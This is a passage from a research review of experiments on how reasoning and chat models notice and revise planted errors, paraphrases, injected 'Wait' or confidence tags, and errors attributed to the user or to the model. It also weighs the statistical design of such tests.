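The random characters partly test whether improbable text is enough to trigger doubt, because a sentence full of stray symbols is very improbable. In five of the nine models, they added less length than the wrong step did, so improbability alone doesn't explain how much reasoning follows an edit. It may still be enough to cause the initial doubt, which also increased after the random characters. The comparison is imperfect because the garbled sentence is still partly legible, so a model may be able to ignore the noise without losing any information.

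Von Recum and colleagues did not match the correct and wrong steps for probability. The chat model wrote the correct steps by always choosing its most likely next token, but it wrote the wrong ones with random sampling and under instructions to mislead. The wrong steps were therefore probably more surprising, which could explain some of the extra doubt after them, as it could in the experiment by Kou and colleagues.

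Some evidence suggests that models do more than skip over planted text as noise. Jia and Mu found that continuations that propagated an error reused more of the planted wording than those that silently recovered. Models also don't seem to reliably recognize that someone has edited their reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that four open reasoning models reported such edits only modestly more accurately than chance, even when warned that edits were possible.

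Inserted text can also be useless without looking strange. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted a model's reasoning with a passage that the same model had written about a different problem. The passage was a fifth as long as the full chain of thought it came from. On mathematics problems that all 15 of their open models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models recovered in only 74.9% of cases on average. On programming problems, the figure was 59.1%.

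The 32-billion-parameter R1 model recovered 69.8% of the time in Li and Goyal's mathematics test, compared with 94% to 99% after von Recum and colleagues inserted a single unrelated sentence. One explanation for the lower rate is that Li and Goyal's passages matched the model's own style, so there was no abrupt change to make it stop and check. But the passages were also much longer than one sentence, which could explain the lower rate instead.

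More capable models did not always recover more often from this kind of distraction. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the ordinary mathematics tests, 82.6%, but recovered in 33.4% of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered in 98.4%.

### How common false alarms are

Even a model that distinguishes errors from correct steps fairly well may raise most of its alarms at correct steps. Kou and colleagues also report sensitivity and criterion for revision markers of every kind, not just "wait". Rearranging the formulas for d′ and c recovers the rates of hits and false alarms:

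z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model has a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.24. This gives z(H) = 0.785 and z(F) = −0.305, so a marker followed about 78% of the prefixes with an error and 38% of the correct ones. The 32-billion-parameter version, which learned from reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, did no better, with markers after about 68% of the prefixes with an error and 35% of the correct ones. Both false-alarm rates count "but" and "however" as markers, though these words often express no doubt.

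Counting only "wait" is stricter, and lowers the seven-billion model's rates to 73.7% and 25.4%. Suppose that one step in ten is wrong. The share of "waits" that follow a mistake would then be

(0.1 × 73.7) / (0.1 × 73.7 + 0.9 × 25.4) ≈ 24%.

If one step in ten were wrong, about three out of four uses of "wait" would follow a correct step, because correct steps are far more numerous. This holds even though the model is nearly three times as likely to write "wait" after a wrong step as after a correct one. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but most uses of "wait" would follow correct steps whenever errors are rare.

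Some of these alarms are routine double-checks. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between a "wait" that comes before a jump in the answer's probability and one that comes after. The earlier kind usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while the later kind checks or restates a solution the model has already reached. Counting markers does not separate the two kinds.

Researchers can also inject doubt where there is no mistake. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," after a correct step and compared how often the model went on to revise it. In the base model, before reinforcement learning, "Wait" had no more effect than "Next". This result relies on a language model's judgment of what counts as a revision, which can be very inaccurate. In a separate blind check of 60 sentences, revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% during reinforcement learning according to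 the main judge's labels, but rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to a panel of human experts.

Von Recum and colleagues avoided the judging problem by scoring final answers. They added "Wait" after each of their seven edits in the logic puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved if at least five of eight continuations were right. Adding "Wait" after a correct step did almost no harm, changing the share solved by between −0.04 and +0.57 percentage points, depending on where it came. After a wrong step it helped by less than one point, mainly because most models already recovered nearly every time. The largest gain, 20.5 points, came when "Wait" followed unrelated reasoning placed early in the chain. This suggests that some models could return to the problem but did not detect on their own that they had left it.

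### What a paraphrase removes

Paraphrasing was the only edit that reduced doubt. The classifier flagged 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in the model's continuation, about half the usual rate. The model continued in the more assertive style of the paraphrased text.

For some models, this harmless change lowered accuracy more than a mistake did. The figures below are the shares of mathematics problems answered correctly when the edit came 10% of the way into the reasoning.

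| Model | After a correct step | After a wrong step | After a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | 93.3% | 91.7% | 77.9% |
| R1 14B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| R1 32B | 98.8% | 97.5% | 83.2% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.1% |

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover, and that paraphrasing hurts because it suppresses doubt. They also report that doubt was slightly more common in continuations that ended with the right answer. The results for the R1 models fit this account, since their reasoning became both much shorter and less accurate. But QwQ-32B's reasoning also became 44% shorter, with almost no loss of accuracy.

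A paraphrase contains no planted error, so any lost accuracy must come from what the model does afterwards, unless the paraphrase itself introduced a mistake. The available checks make it unlikely that such mistakes explain most of the loss. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 sampled mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals. The loss was also greatest for the earliest edits, when the chat model had the least text to get wrong. When the edits came 90% of the way through, the 14-billion-parameter R1 model was right 96.9% of the time.

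The change of style is a more likely cause, but it affects more than expressions of doubt. In the printed example, an informal opening ("Okay, so I need to solve this problem") becomes "To solve this problem, I need to find a two-digit number". The new wording resembles a finished solution, and the R1 models may continue it as one, with fewer steps and less exploration. To isolate the effect of doubt, researchers could put only the hesitant phrases back into the paraphrase and see whether accuracy recovers.

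### Injecting doubt instead of an error

The opposite experiment leaves the model's reasoning alone and changes how confident the model appears to be in it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7B). All four are instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests), and none is a reasoning model.

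The models solved school and competition mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they gave two percentages for their confidence, one in that step and one in everything so far being correct. Theron kept problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that failure did not simply mean the problem was too hard for it. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, then located the first wrong step in each solution using a reference answer. This produced 2,017 solutions containing the models' own errors. On a separate set of 100 incorrect solutions with known errors, Claude identified the exact step in 85.

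The models' stated confidence barely reacted to these errors. At the first wrong step, average confidence in that step ranged from 95.3% in Qwen to 99.9% in Phi-4. Confidence in the solution so far dropped by at least ten points at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also dropped that much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

Theron used AUROC to measure whether the models were less confident in wrong steps than in correct ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step receives lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the four models' confidence in the solution so far scored between 0.500 and 0.561. The step number alone predicted errors better than the models' confidence did.

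Theron then cut each solution after the wrong step and replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%. Theron made the same replacements after correct steps at matching depths in other solutions. Since the two versions differ only in the numbers, any difference in the continuations comes from the expressed doubt. Half of the runs used the ordinary instructions, and the other half added an instruction to re-examine previous steps and fix any error whenever the model's confidence in the solution so far fell below 50%.

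| Model | Instructions | Right answers after a wrong step: 95% tag → 10% tag | Right answers after a correct step: 95% tag → 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Ordinary | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
| Qwen | Re-examine | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% |
| Llama | Ordinary | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Llama | Re-examine | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% |
| Mistral | Ordinary | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
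| Mistral | Re-examine | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% |
| Phi-4 | Ordinary | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% |
| Phi-4 | Re-examine | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% |

The low tag helped every model correct its own errors but also made each one abandon some correct solutions. The Phi-4 results are the least certain because they come from 25 solutions with an error and 18 without. Phi-4's loss after correct steps under the re-examine instruction could be due to chance.

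Qwen made some corrections without mentioning them. Under ordinary instructions, it reached the right answer in 27.5% of continuations after the low tag, but Theron's search for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate" found any in only 12.5%, so at least 15% of the continuations ended correctly without any of the listed words. Some of these would have succeeded anyway, since continuing from the error with Qwen's original percentages led to the right answer 21.4% of the time.

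### Re-examining good work and bad

Under the re-examine instruction, models that saw a low tag revisited correct steps nearly as often as wrong ones. The table gives the share of continuations containing one of the listed words.

| Model | Wrong step, 95% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag | Correct step, 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.7% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama | 49.1% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral | 4.2% | 29.5% | 23.7% |
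| Phi-4 | 17.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

The near-equality arises partly because the model is following its instruction to re-examine its work when its confidence is low, and the tag makes its confidence low. Checking a correct step is fine under those conditions, but replacing it is harmful. Llama replaced correct steps often enough that its share of right answers after correct steps fell by 22.8 points.

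With the 95% tag, by contrast, Llama did respond to its mistakes. It used words of reconsideration in 49.1% of continuations after a wrong step, whereas no model did so in more than 4.5% after a correct one. Llama's sensitivity (d′) was at least 1.67 with this tag but about 0.04 with the low tag, which hid the difference by making Llama reconsider almost everything. Although Llama's confidence hardly changed at the moment of the error, it often used words of reconsideration later. The word search covered the whole continuation, so it would include cases in which the mistake led to an impossible result several steps later.

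Theron concludes that these models fail to correct themselves mainly because they do not detect their errors, not because they cannot respond to doubt once it is present. The tag experiment supports the claim about detection, but it also shows that the models are poor at repairing errors. After a wrong step with the low tag, Llama rechecked its work in 92.3% of continuations but reached the right answer in only 32.5%. No model reached the right answer more than 43% of the time, even after a sentence identifying the wrong step.

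The losses after correct steps were much larger than in reasoning models, where adding "Wait" after a correct step did almost no harm. Reasoning training may have taught those models to check a step without discarding it. But von Recum and colleagues used problems that every model had already solved, whereas Theron chose problems that the models often failed. A tag of 10% is also a much stronger claim than "Wait", and these models would almost never write one themselves. Theron used a sentence beginning with "Wait" after wrong steps but never after correct ones, so the two experiments cannot show whether training accounts for the difference.

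### When injected doubt is worth the cost

Whether injecting doubt helps overall depends on how often it lands on an actual mistake. Suppose a separate program checks each step and inserts a 10% tag when it suspects an error. Let p be its precision, the share of flagged steps that are in fact wrong. Let g be the gain in right answers when the flagged step is wrong, and h the loss when it is correct. The average change per flagged step is then

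p × g − (1 − p) × h.

This is positive when

p > h / (g + h).

For Llama under ordinary instructions, the low tag raised the share of right answers after wrong steps from 10.6% to 20.8%, so g is 10.2 points. After correct steps it lowered the share from 81.8% to 68.8%, so h is 13.0. The break-even precision is therefore

13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%.

For Llama, the tags do more harm than good if fewer than 56% of the flagged steps are wrong. Under the same instructions, this threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. The re-examine instruction lowers it to 28% for Qwen and 21% for Phi-4, but raises it to 59% for Llama and 81% for Mistral, whose small gains do not make up for the correct work it abandons.

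Llama's own confidence would be a poor substitute for the separate program. If one step in ten were wrong, and drops in confidence were as common as Theron measured, only about 19% of the drops would mark a mistake:

(0.1 × 8.7) / (0.1 × 8.7 + 0.9 × 4.1) ≈ 19%.

To reach 56%, more than a third of all steps would have to be wrong.

The formula also treats each flag in isolation, but a program that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Theron gives the example of a program that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. If the first mistake comes at step six, the chance of no false alarm in the first five steps is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In the other 23% of solutions, the program would prompt the model to doubt correct reasoning before any mistake had occurred.

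## Whether position and length explain revision

A rule that uses only the step number can appear to detect errors, because errors accumulate late in a chain of thought. Theron tested such a rule, which rates later steps as more suspect, on solutions by the four chat models that rated their own confidence. Theron labelled the first wrong step and every step after it as off-track. The rule separated off-track from on-track steps with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

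The rule gets this score without using the mathematical content of the steps, largely because of how the steps are labelled. If a six-step solution first goes wrong at step four, steps four to six are labelled off-track and steps one to three are not, so the step number perfectly separates the two groups within that solution. Pooling solutions that go wrong at different points weakens the separation but doesn't remove it.

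The models' stated confidence in the solution so far did worse than the rule, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60. Llama had the highest score of the four, but it partly reflected position, falling from 0.60 to 0.56 when Theron compared steps only with others that had the same step number. The same comparison raised Qwen's score from 0.51 to 0.54, probably because its confidence tends to rise gradually over a solution, which had hidden a slight response to errors.

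Revision markers could mislead in the same way. A model that wrote "Wait" only in the second half of its chains would seem to be noticing mistakes, because most off-track steps occur there. A continuation test controls for position if the planted error and the harmless change come at the same step, as they do in the experiments by Kou's group and by von Recum and colleagues. In both, models reacted more to the error than to the harmless change, so position can't fully explain the revisions.

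Von Recum and colleagues also report how much extra reasoning models wrote at each of their five cut points. A wrong step added more than a correct one at all five, by 3 to 7 percentage points at the first four and by 19 at the last. These figures are averages over nine models, and most of the average comes from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which wrote several times as much after every edit. The larger gap at the last cut point could be due to that model alone, rather than to a general tendency to respond more strongly to late errors.

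### Where a planted error does most harm

Position may still affect how well a model recovers, but the evidence conflicts. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that late errors do the most damage. They took GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model, and either changed a number slightly or replaced an operator with its inverse, then had the model resume from the altered step.

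| Steps in the solution | Altered step | Type of error | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Number | 95.75% | 81.11% | 14.64 |
| 4 | 3 | Number | 95.75% | 66.19% | 29.56 |
| 4 | 4 | Number | 95.75% | 44.06% | 51.69 |
| 2 | 2 | Operator | 98.85% | 54.88% | 43.97 |
| 3 | 2 | Operator | 96.19% | 78.28% | 17.91 |
| 3 | 3 | Operator | 96.19% | 39.41% | 56.78 |

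The paper's appendix contradicts the first three rows. It gives drops of 59.92%, 60.47% and 61.70% for changed numbers at steps two, three and four, so position has almost no effect in these figures. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The appendix also gives two figures for operators, 69.67% and 80.80%, but both concern the last step of a solution, so they don't measure the effect of early errors.

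Zhang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that late errors reduce accuracy more. Their correction method re-checks suspicious steps and gives late ones more weight. With Llama-3.1-8B, it solved 86.9% of GSM8K problems, against 84.3% when all positions had equal weight. However, changing the weights may also change how many steps the method re-checks.

Jia and Mu found the opposite order. Errors planted a quarter of the way through a solution propagated in 33.5% of Gemma's continuations, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three-quarters. The improvement came entirely from silent recovery, which rose from 37.2% to 53.9%. Explicit revision fell from 29.3% to 23.6%, according to the published labels, which overcount it. Without harmless changes for comparison, these results can't show whether Gemma was worse at detecting late errors or less likely to re-check anything late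 in a solution.

Von Recum and colleagues also found that earlier edits tended to do more harm, but the effect was clearer for other kinds of edits than for mistakes. Most of their models recovered from nearly all wrong steps, so position could make little difference. Paraphrases, however, lowered the 14-billion-parameter R1 model's accuracy far more when they came early than late. When "Wait" was added after unrelated reasoning, the gain in logic puzzles solved shrank from 20.5 points at the earliest cut point to 6.7 at the latest, while after a wrong step it stayed below one point throughout. These reasoning models seem most vulnerable to losing track of the problem early on, and much less vulnerable to a single wrong step.

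### Steps remaining and the final answer

Part of the conflict comes from what "late" means. In a short word problem, the last step usually states the answer. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' paper, a baker makes 120 cookies, sells a quarter of them and bakes 30 more. When the last step is changed to "90 + 30 = 115", the model gives a total of 115. The edit has overwritten the answer, so the model only has to copy it. When the error is in the first step instead (120 / 4 = 25), the model recalculates and reaches 120.

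Jia and Mu made their late edits three-quarters of the way through, with at least one step still to go. By the 90% point in a reasoning model's chain, however, the model has often found the answer and checked it, so the right answer probably already appears before the planted error.

The operator rows in the table support this explanation. An error in step two lowered the score by 17.91 points when a third step followed and by 43.97 points when step two was the last. Since both errors were in step two, distance from the end must matter more than distance from the beginning, unless the problems themselves account for the gap. Difficulty is unlikely to be the reason, because the model did slightly better on two-step problems before the edit.

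The clearest evidence on overwritten answers comes from *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026). The experiment gave models a finished chain of thought and asked for the answer, so it tests how models read reasoning, not how they continue it. Corrupting the last third of GSM8K solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the closing statement of the answer and repeated the corruption, accuracy fell by 4 points. In a synthetic set of problems whose last steps never stated the answer, corrupting the first third rather than the last lowered accuracy.

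Models differ in how often they follow a wrong final answer. When Garcia put a wrong final answer after correct reasoning, the accuracy of several 7-billion-parameter models fell to or close to zero. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong answer in 30% of cases, and Qwen2.5-32B did so in about 1%.

Reasoning training does not guarantee that a model will resist inserted errors. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed single digits in the results at the ends of DeepSeek-R1's calculations, then pasted the reasoning into a new prompt as the model's "previous thought". In one case the correct product was 159,973,388,714,262 and the altered one had a 9 in place of an 8. The model reworked the multiplication and reached the correct final sum, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, but gave the altered product as its result. On six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi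 k1.5 and Doubao adopted the changed digit, while o3-mini resisted it. The sample is tiny. The experiment shows that altered results can mislead models, but not that their position is the reason, because it never made the same change early in a chain.

Overwriting cannot explain why, in the first three rows of the table, an error in step three of four did twice as much damage as one in step two, since neither step was the last. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "semantic commitment", meaning that the model becomes tied to its line of reasoning and stops considering alternatives, but they did not test this separately from the number of steps left. Garcia found that, while generating, models had settled on their final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. This is evidence against the answer being fixed long before the model writes it, but a model could still be committed to its intermediate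 results.

In Jia and Mu's raw figures, errors propagated in 19.7% of continuations with one or two steps left and in 41.0% with nine or more. This seems to count against the simpler explanation that each remaining step gives the model another chance to notice the error. But solutions with many steps left are long, and long solutions tend to belong to hard problems, which could hide such an effect.

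Matching the number of remaining steps does not solve this. Among continuations with three or four steps left, the rates were 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones, so the steady decline disappears. The reason is arithmetic. If p is the fraction of the solution already written and r the number of steps left, the total number of steps is

K = r / (1 − p).

If three or four steps remain after an error, the whole solution has about four or five steps when the error is at the 25% point and 12 to 16 when it is at the 75% point. The comparison therefore triples the total length while holding the remaining steps fixed. Jia and Mu attribute the high figure for late errors to short chains from hard tasks, but by this formula the chains with late errors are the longest in that group. They are probably right that difficulty matters, because the figure for late errors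 was 38.1% on BIG-Bench Hard and only 4.8% on GSM8K.

The studies also used different types of edit. About nine in ten of Jia and Mu's continuations came after false statements written in words, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed only numbers and operators.

Position also has no consistent effect when models judge a finished text. In *StepBench* (2026), a test of everyday procedures, Gemini 3 Flash detected the incorrect step 64.9% of the time when it came first and 77.0% when it came last. For the much smaller Qwen3 4B, the figures were 27.2% and 59.7%. The paper warns that the procedures at each position also differ in content and length. By contrast, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that models acting as judges reacted more to false statements at the start of a reasoning chain than at the end.

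### Three kinds of length

Length can mean the length of the whole chain, the length of the inserted text, or the distance between an error and the point where the model might revise it. Each could affect revision for a different reason.

The total length of a chain is hard to separate from the difficulty of the problem. Before any edits, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98.85% of the GSM8K problems that took it two steps, 95.75% of those that took four, and 67.24% of those that took eight. If a model recovers less often in eight-step solutions, the reason may be that the problems are harder rather than that the solutions are longer.

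Making a model write more does not by itself make it much better at recovering from errors. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a test on 193 pairs of correct and corrupted openings. Pushing the base model along an internal direction that lengthens its reasoning brought recovery to at most 17.9%, and pushing harder made recovery collapse. After reinforcement learning, the model recovered in 42.9% to 52.6% of cases, even though some of its continuations were shorter than before.

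Some studies have already controlled for the length of the inserted text. Cui and colleagues replaced digits one for one because results with added or missing digits tended to trigger a check of the number's format, which is unrelated to whether the model follows the calculation. This is direct evidence that a change in length can itself trigger checking. Garcia likewise kept altered steps at their original length. Von Recum and colleagues did not match the lengths of their insertions, so the strong reaction to a Wikipedia paragraph may be partly due to its length.

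The distance from the error has received the least attention. A continuation test normally cuts the chain right after the planted mistake, so the distance is zero in every condition. Theron also injected doubt only at the error, and names delayed injection as future work. Von Recum and colleagues came closer by inserting up to five spaced-out wrong steps per logic puzzle. Accuracy fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, and from 95.0% to 88.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model. But each extra step added an error, made the chain longer and put the last error later, so the decline has at least three possible causes.

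### A design that would separate them

No published experiment appears to vary error, position and length independently. Von Recum and colleagues come closest, because they put both correct and wrong steps at five positions, but they did not vary length separately.

A factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors, could check whether position and length explain revision by using eight versions of each reasoning chain. Half the versions would contain a planted error, and half a harmless change of the same length to which the model assigns about the same probability. Half would have the edit in an early step and half in a later one. Half would also have correct but redundant sentences before the edit, such as "The baker started with 120 cookies." This padding moves the edit further into the text without changing the problem or the remaining work.

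The number of remaining steps needs its own control. The experimenter can add a task to the end of the question, such as having the baker give half the remaining cookies to a neighbor, which adds a step without moving the edited one. The experimenter can also vary the distance from the error by adding neutral sentences after the edit, before the model continues.

Edits should not change the step that states the answer, unless the experimenter alters the answer as a separate factor. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) alters it separately in a test of a model that grades solutions. One version corrupts the reasoning and keeps the right answer, another changes only the final answer, and a third replaces the answer's value everywhere so that the reasoning agrees with the wrong answer.

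For each position, the quantity to calculate is again the revision rate after planted errors minus the rate after harmless changes, here called D.

Suppose a model revises 20% of the time after early edits and 50% after late ones, whether or not the edit is an error. D is then zero at both positions, and position alone explains the difference in revision rates. If D is positive and the same at both positions, the model is equally sensitive to errors at each, even if it re-checks more often late in the chain. If D is larger late than early, position changes the model's sensitivity to errors. To test for an effect of length, D can be compared in the same way between chains with and without padding.

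Detecting a difference between two values of D takes a lot of data. If revision rates are near 50% and each of the four groups has n independent continuations, the standard error of the difference is about 1/√n. With 400 continuations per group, that is five percentage points, so a ten-point change in sensitivity would be barely distinguishable from chance. Continuations of the same problem are also not independent, so the design needs many problems, not just many samples from a few.

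Existing data could provide a partial check with less work. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, compared remedies for 312 failures and found that going back a step helped most when the failure came early. This pattern had the same direction within each third of episode length and each quarter of task difficulty. Jia and Mu say their sample is too small to control for position, remaining steps and difficulty together.

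## Presenting the same mistake as the user's or the model's own

Ordinary chat models correct a mistake much more often when it appears in the user's message than when the same words appear in their own reply. Tsui built Self-Correction Bench, first published in July 2025 and since revised, to measure this gap. In the simplest case, the question is "What is the answer of 1+1?" and the mistake is "The answer is 3." In one version, the user's message contains both sentences, and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the model must continue a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3."

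The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 ("Self-correct Like I am 5") contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with wrong answers generated by a program. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school word problems, and GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake of understanding, planning or calculation into each solution. PRM800K-SC contains 448 competition problems with wrong solutions containing real errors by a language model other than the one under test.

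Tsui counts only whether the model ends with the right answer, so silent recoveries count as corrections. These are the averages for 14 open models, none of them a reasoning model:

| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

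Tsui summarizes the gap as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

For example, Llama-3.1-8B solved 65.2% of the GSM8K-SC problems when the error was presented as the user's and 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. A value of zero means the error's placement makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better with errors in its own reply.

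The blind spot is the proportional drop in models' success at correcting an error when it moves from the user's message to their own reply. It averages 64.5% over the 14 models and three datasets. Tsui sometimes describes this figure as the share of their own errors that models fail to correct, but that share is about 71% by the averages in the table, compared with about 20% for errors in the user's message.

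The blind spot is a ratio, so it can look large even when the gap is small. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B went from 18.1% to 2.0%, a blind spot of 89% from a gap of 16 points. On GSM8K-SC, Qwen2.5-7B went from 89.5% to 19.0%, a smaller blind spot (79%) from a gap of 70 points.

Tsui also tested two closed models from Anthropic:

| Model | Dataset | User's message | Model's reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
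| Claude 3.5 Haiku | SCLI5 | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | GSM8K-SC | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | PRM800K-SC | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SCLI5 | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GSM8K-SC | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | PRM800K-SC | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest questions when the error was in its own reply. It must have known which letter comes after A. A more likely reason is that "The answer is C" is already a complete reply, so the model had nothing left to write. Several open models often returned an empty continuation, which Tsui takes as a sign that they were unaware of the error. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4% of the trivial errors in its own reply and 25.4% of those in competition problems. Tsui's main test stops the reply before it states an answer in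 the two harder datasets. The blind spot was much larger when the reply already included the answer.

### What changes along with the speaker

Moving the error from the model's reply to the user's message changes its apparent author, but it also lets the model start a new reply and solve the problem from the beginning, instead of continuing from the middle of a faulty solution. The user's version may also imply a request, since people who show an assistant their working usually want to know whether it is right. Tsui notes that the error is "positioned differently" in the two versions, but the benchmark has no condition that changes the speaker without changing the error's position.

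The results therefore fit an explanation that has little to do with authorship. A chat model may continue past a mistake in its own reply because the replies it was trained on almost never contain corrections. Tsui favors a version of this explanation and counted revision markers in public training data. In the ordinary chat datasets, at least 95% of examples contain no more than two markers, and usually no more than one. The median example in OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning traces, contains 170. The count includes everyday words such as "But" and "No", and reasoning traces are far longer than chat replies, so the difference in markers per word must be smaller than these figures suggest.

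Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. Llama-3.3-70B tracked shuffled objects correctly in 93.1% of cases after an error in the user's message, but in only 12.7% after an error in its own reply. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored 97.3% and 95.0%. On logical deduction problems, however, it still had a blind spot of 23%, half that of Llama-3.3-70B. Training on traces that contain corrections can evidently remove much of the gap, although it also changes many other things about a model.

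Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, and a negative one in some. Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off, which allows a comparison within the same model. Averaged over the datasets, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 12.1% of the errors in its own reply with thinking off and 84.3% with thinking on. Appending "Wait" with thinking off raised the rate to 88.4%, so the model was able to correct these errors in both modes.

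Appending "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% across the 14 ordinary models. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on GSM8K-SC and PRM800K-SC. The benchmark has no harmless changes for comparison, so it doesn't measure how many correct solutions the models would abandon after "Wait". Theron's chat models abandoned some after a low-confidence tag. The same limitation applies to the markers that reasoning models produce on their own. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus opened 67.7% of its GSM8K-SC continuations with "Wait", but in von Recum and colleagues' experiment it also wrote far more after correct steps.

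### Changing the role inside the model

One of Tsui's experiments does keep the text and its position fixed. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Tsui used GSM8K-SC to find a direction in these activations that corresponds to the speaker's role. Tsui then steered the model by pushing its activations along that direction while it continued its own faulty reply.

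At a moderate strength, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while steering equally hard in a random direction left it at 1.9%. The increase closed a little over a third of the gap to the 65.2% that Llama reached when the errors were in the user's message. Qwen2.5-7B's share rose from 19.0% to 31.4%, and to 60.8% with stronger steering. On PRM800K-SC, steering in the same direction raised Llama's share from 2.0% to 13.4%.

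Something in how these models represent the conversation therefore affects whether they correct the error. It may be authorship, but it could just as well be the start of a new reply, because role and position change together in the data that the direction comes from. The controls were also not always neutral. On SCLI5, the random push lowered Llama from 13.6% to zero, which makes the steered result of 48.6% look better by comparison than it should.

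### Designs that separate role from authorship

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, come closer to isolating the effect of the role label. They put a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a block marked as the model's own thought. They then repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool's output or a system message (the channel that normally carries a developer's instructions), and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the baseline, they asked for the audit without repeating the claim. They measured whether the model explicitly rejected the claim, meaning that it named the claim and said it was wrong.

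Repeating the claim under some outside label significantly increased explicit rejections in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Repetition itself draws attention to a claim, so for Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic they also tried repeating it in other ways:

| Where the repeated claim appeared | Explicit rejections |
|---|---|
| Not repeated | 16.7% |
| In the model's own thought | 23.3% |
| In brackets, after "NOTE:" or in a plain tag, with no role label | 33.3% to 40.0% |
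| In a user message | 43.3% |
| In a system message, with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| In a system message, with the tag "memory" | 70.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the failure to self-correct is largely an artifact of role labels, but their controls suggest a narrower explanation. Most of the gain came from the word "memory", perhaps because it gives the model something to refer to when it rejects the claim. The user message beat the best wrapper without a role by only one problem in 30, and the system role with a nonsense tag did no better than brackets. With an instruction to point out wrong values "by name", the memory message's advantage shrank from 53 points to 7, though it stayed between 27 and 53 points under the other wordings.

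The labels also had no significant effect on final answers. When the mistake was labeled as the model's own and the prompt added only a request for an audit, Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly in 76.7% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 70.0%. In Tsui's GSM8K-SC test, where the same models had to continue the faulty reply, they answered correctly in 58.0% and 27.5% of cases. The problems differ and the request for an audit must help, but the comparison suggests that continuing an unfinished reply accounts for a good part of Tsui's gap.

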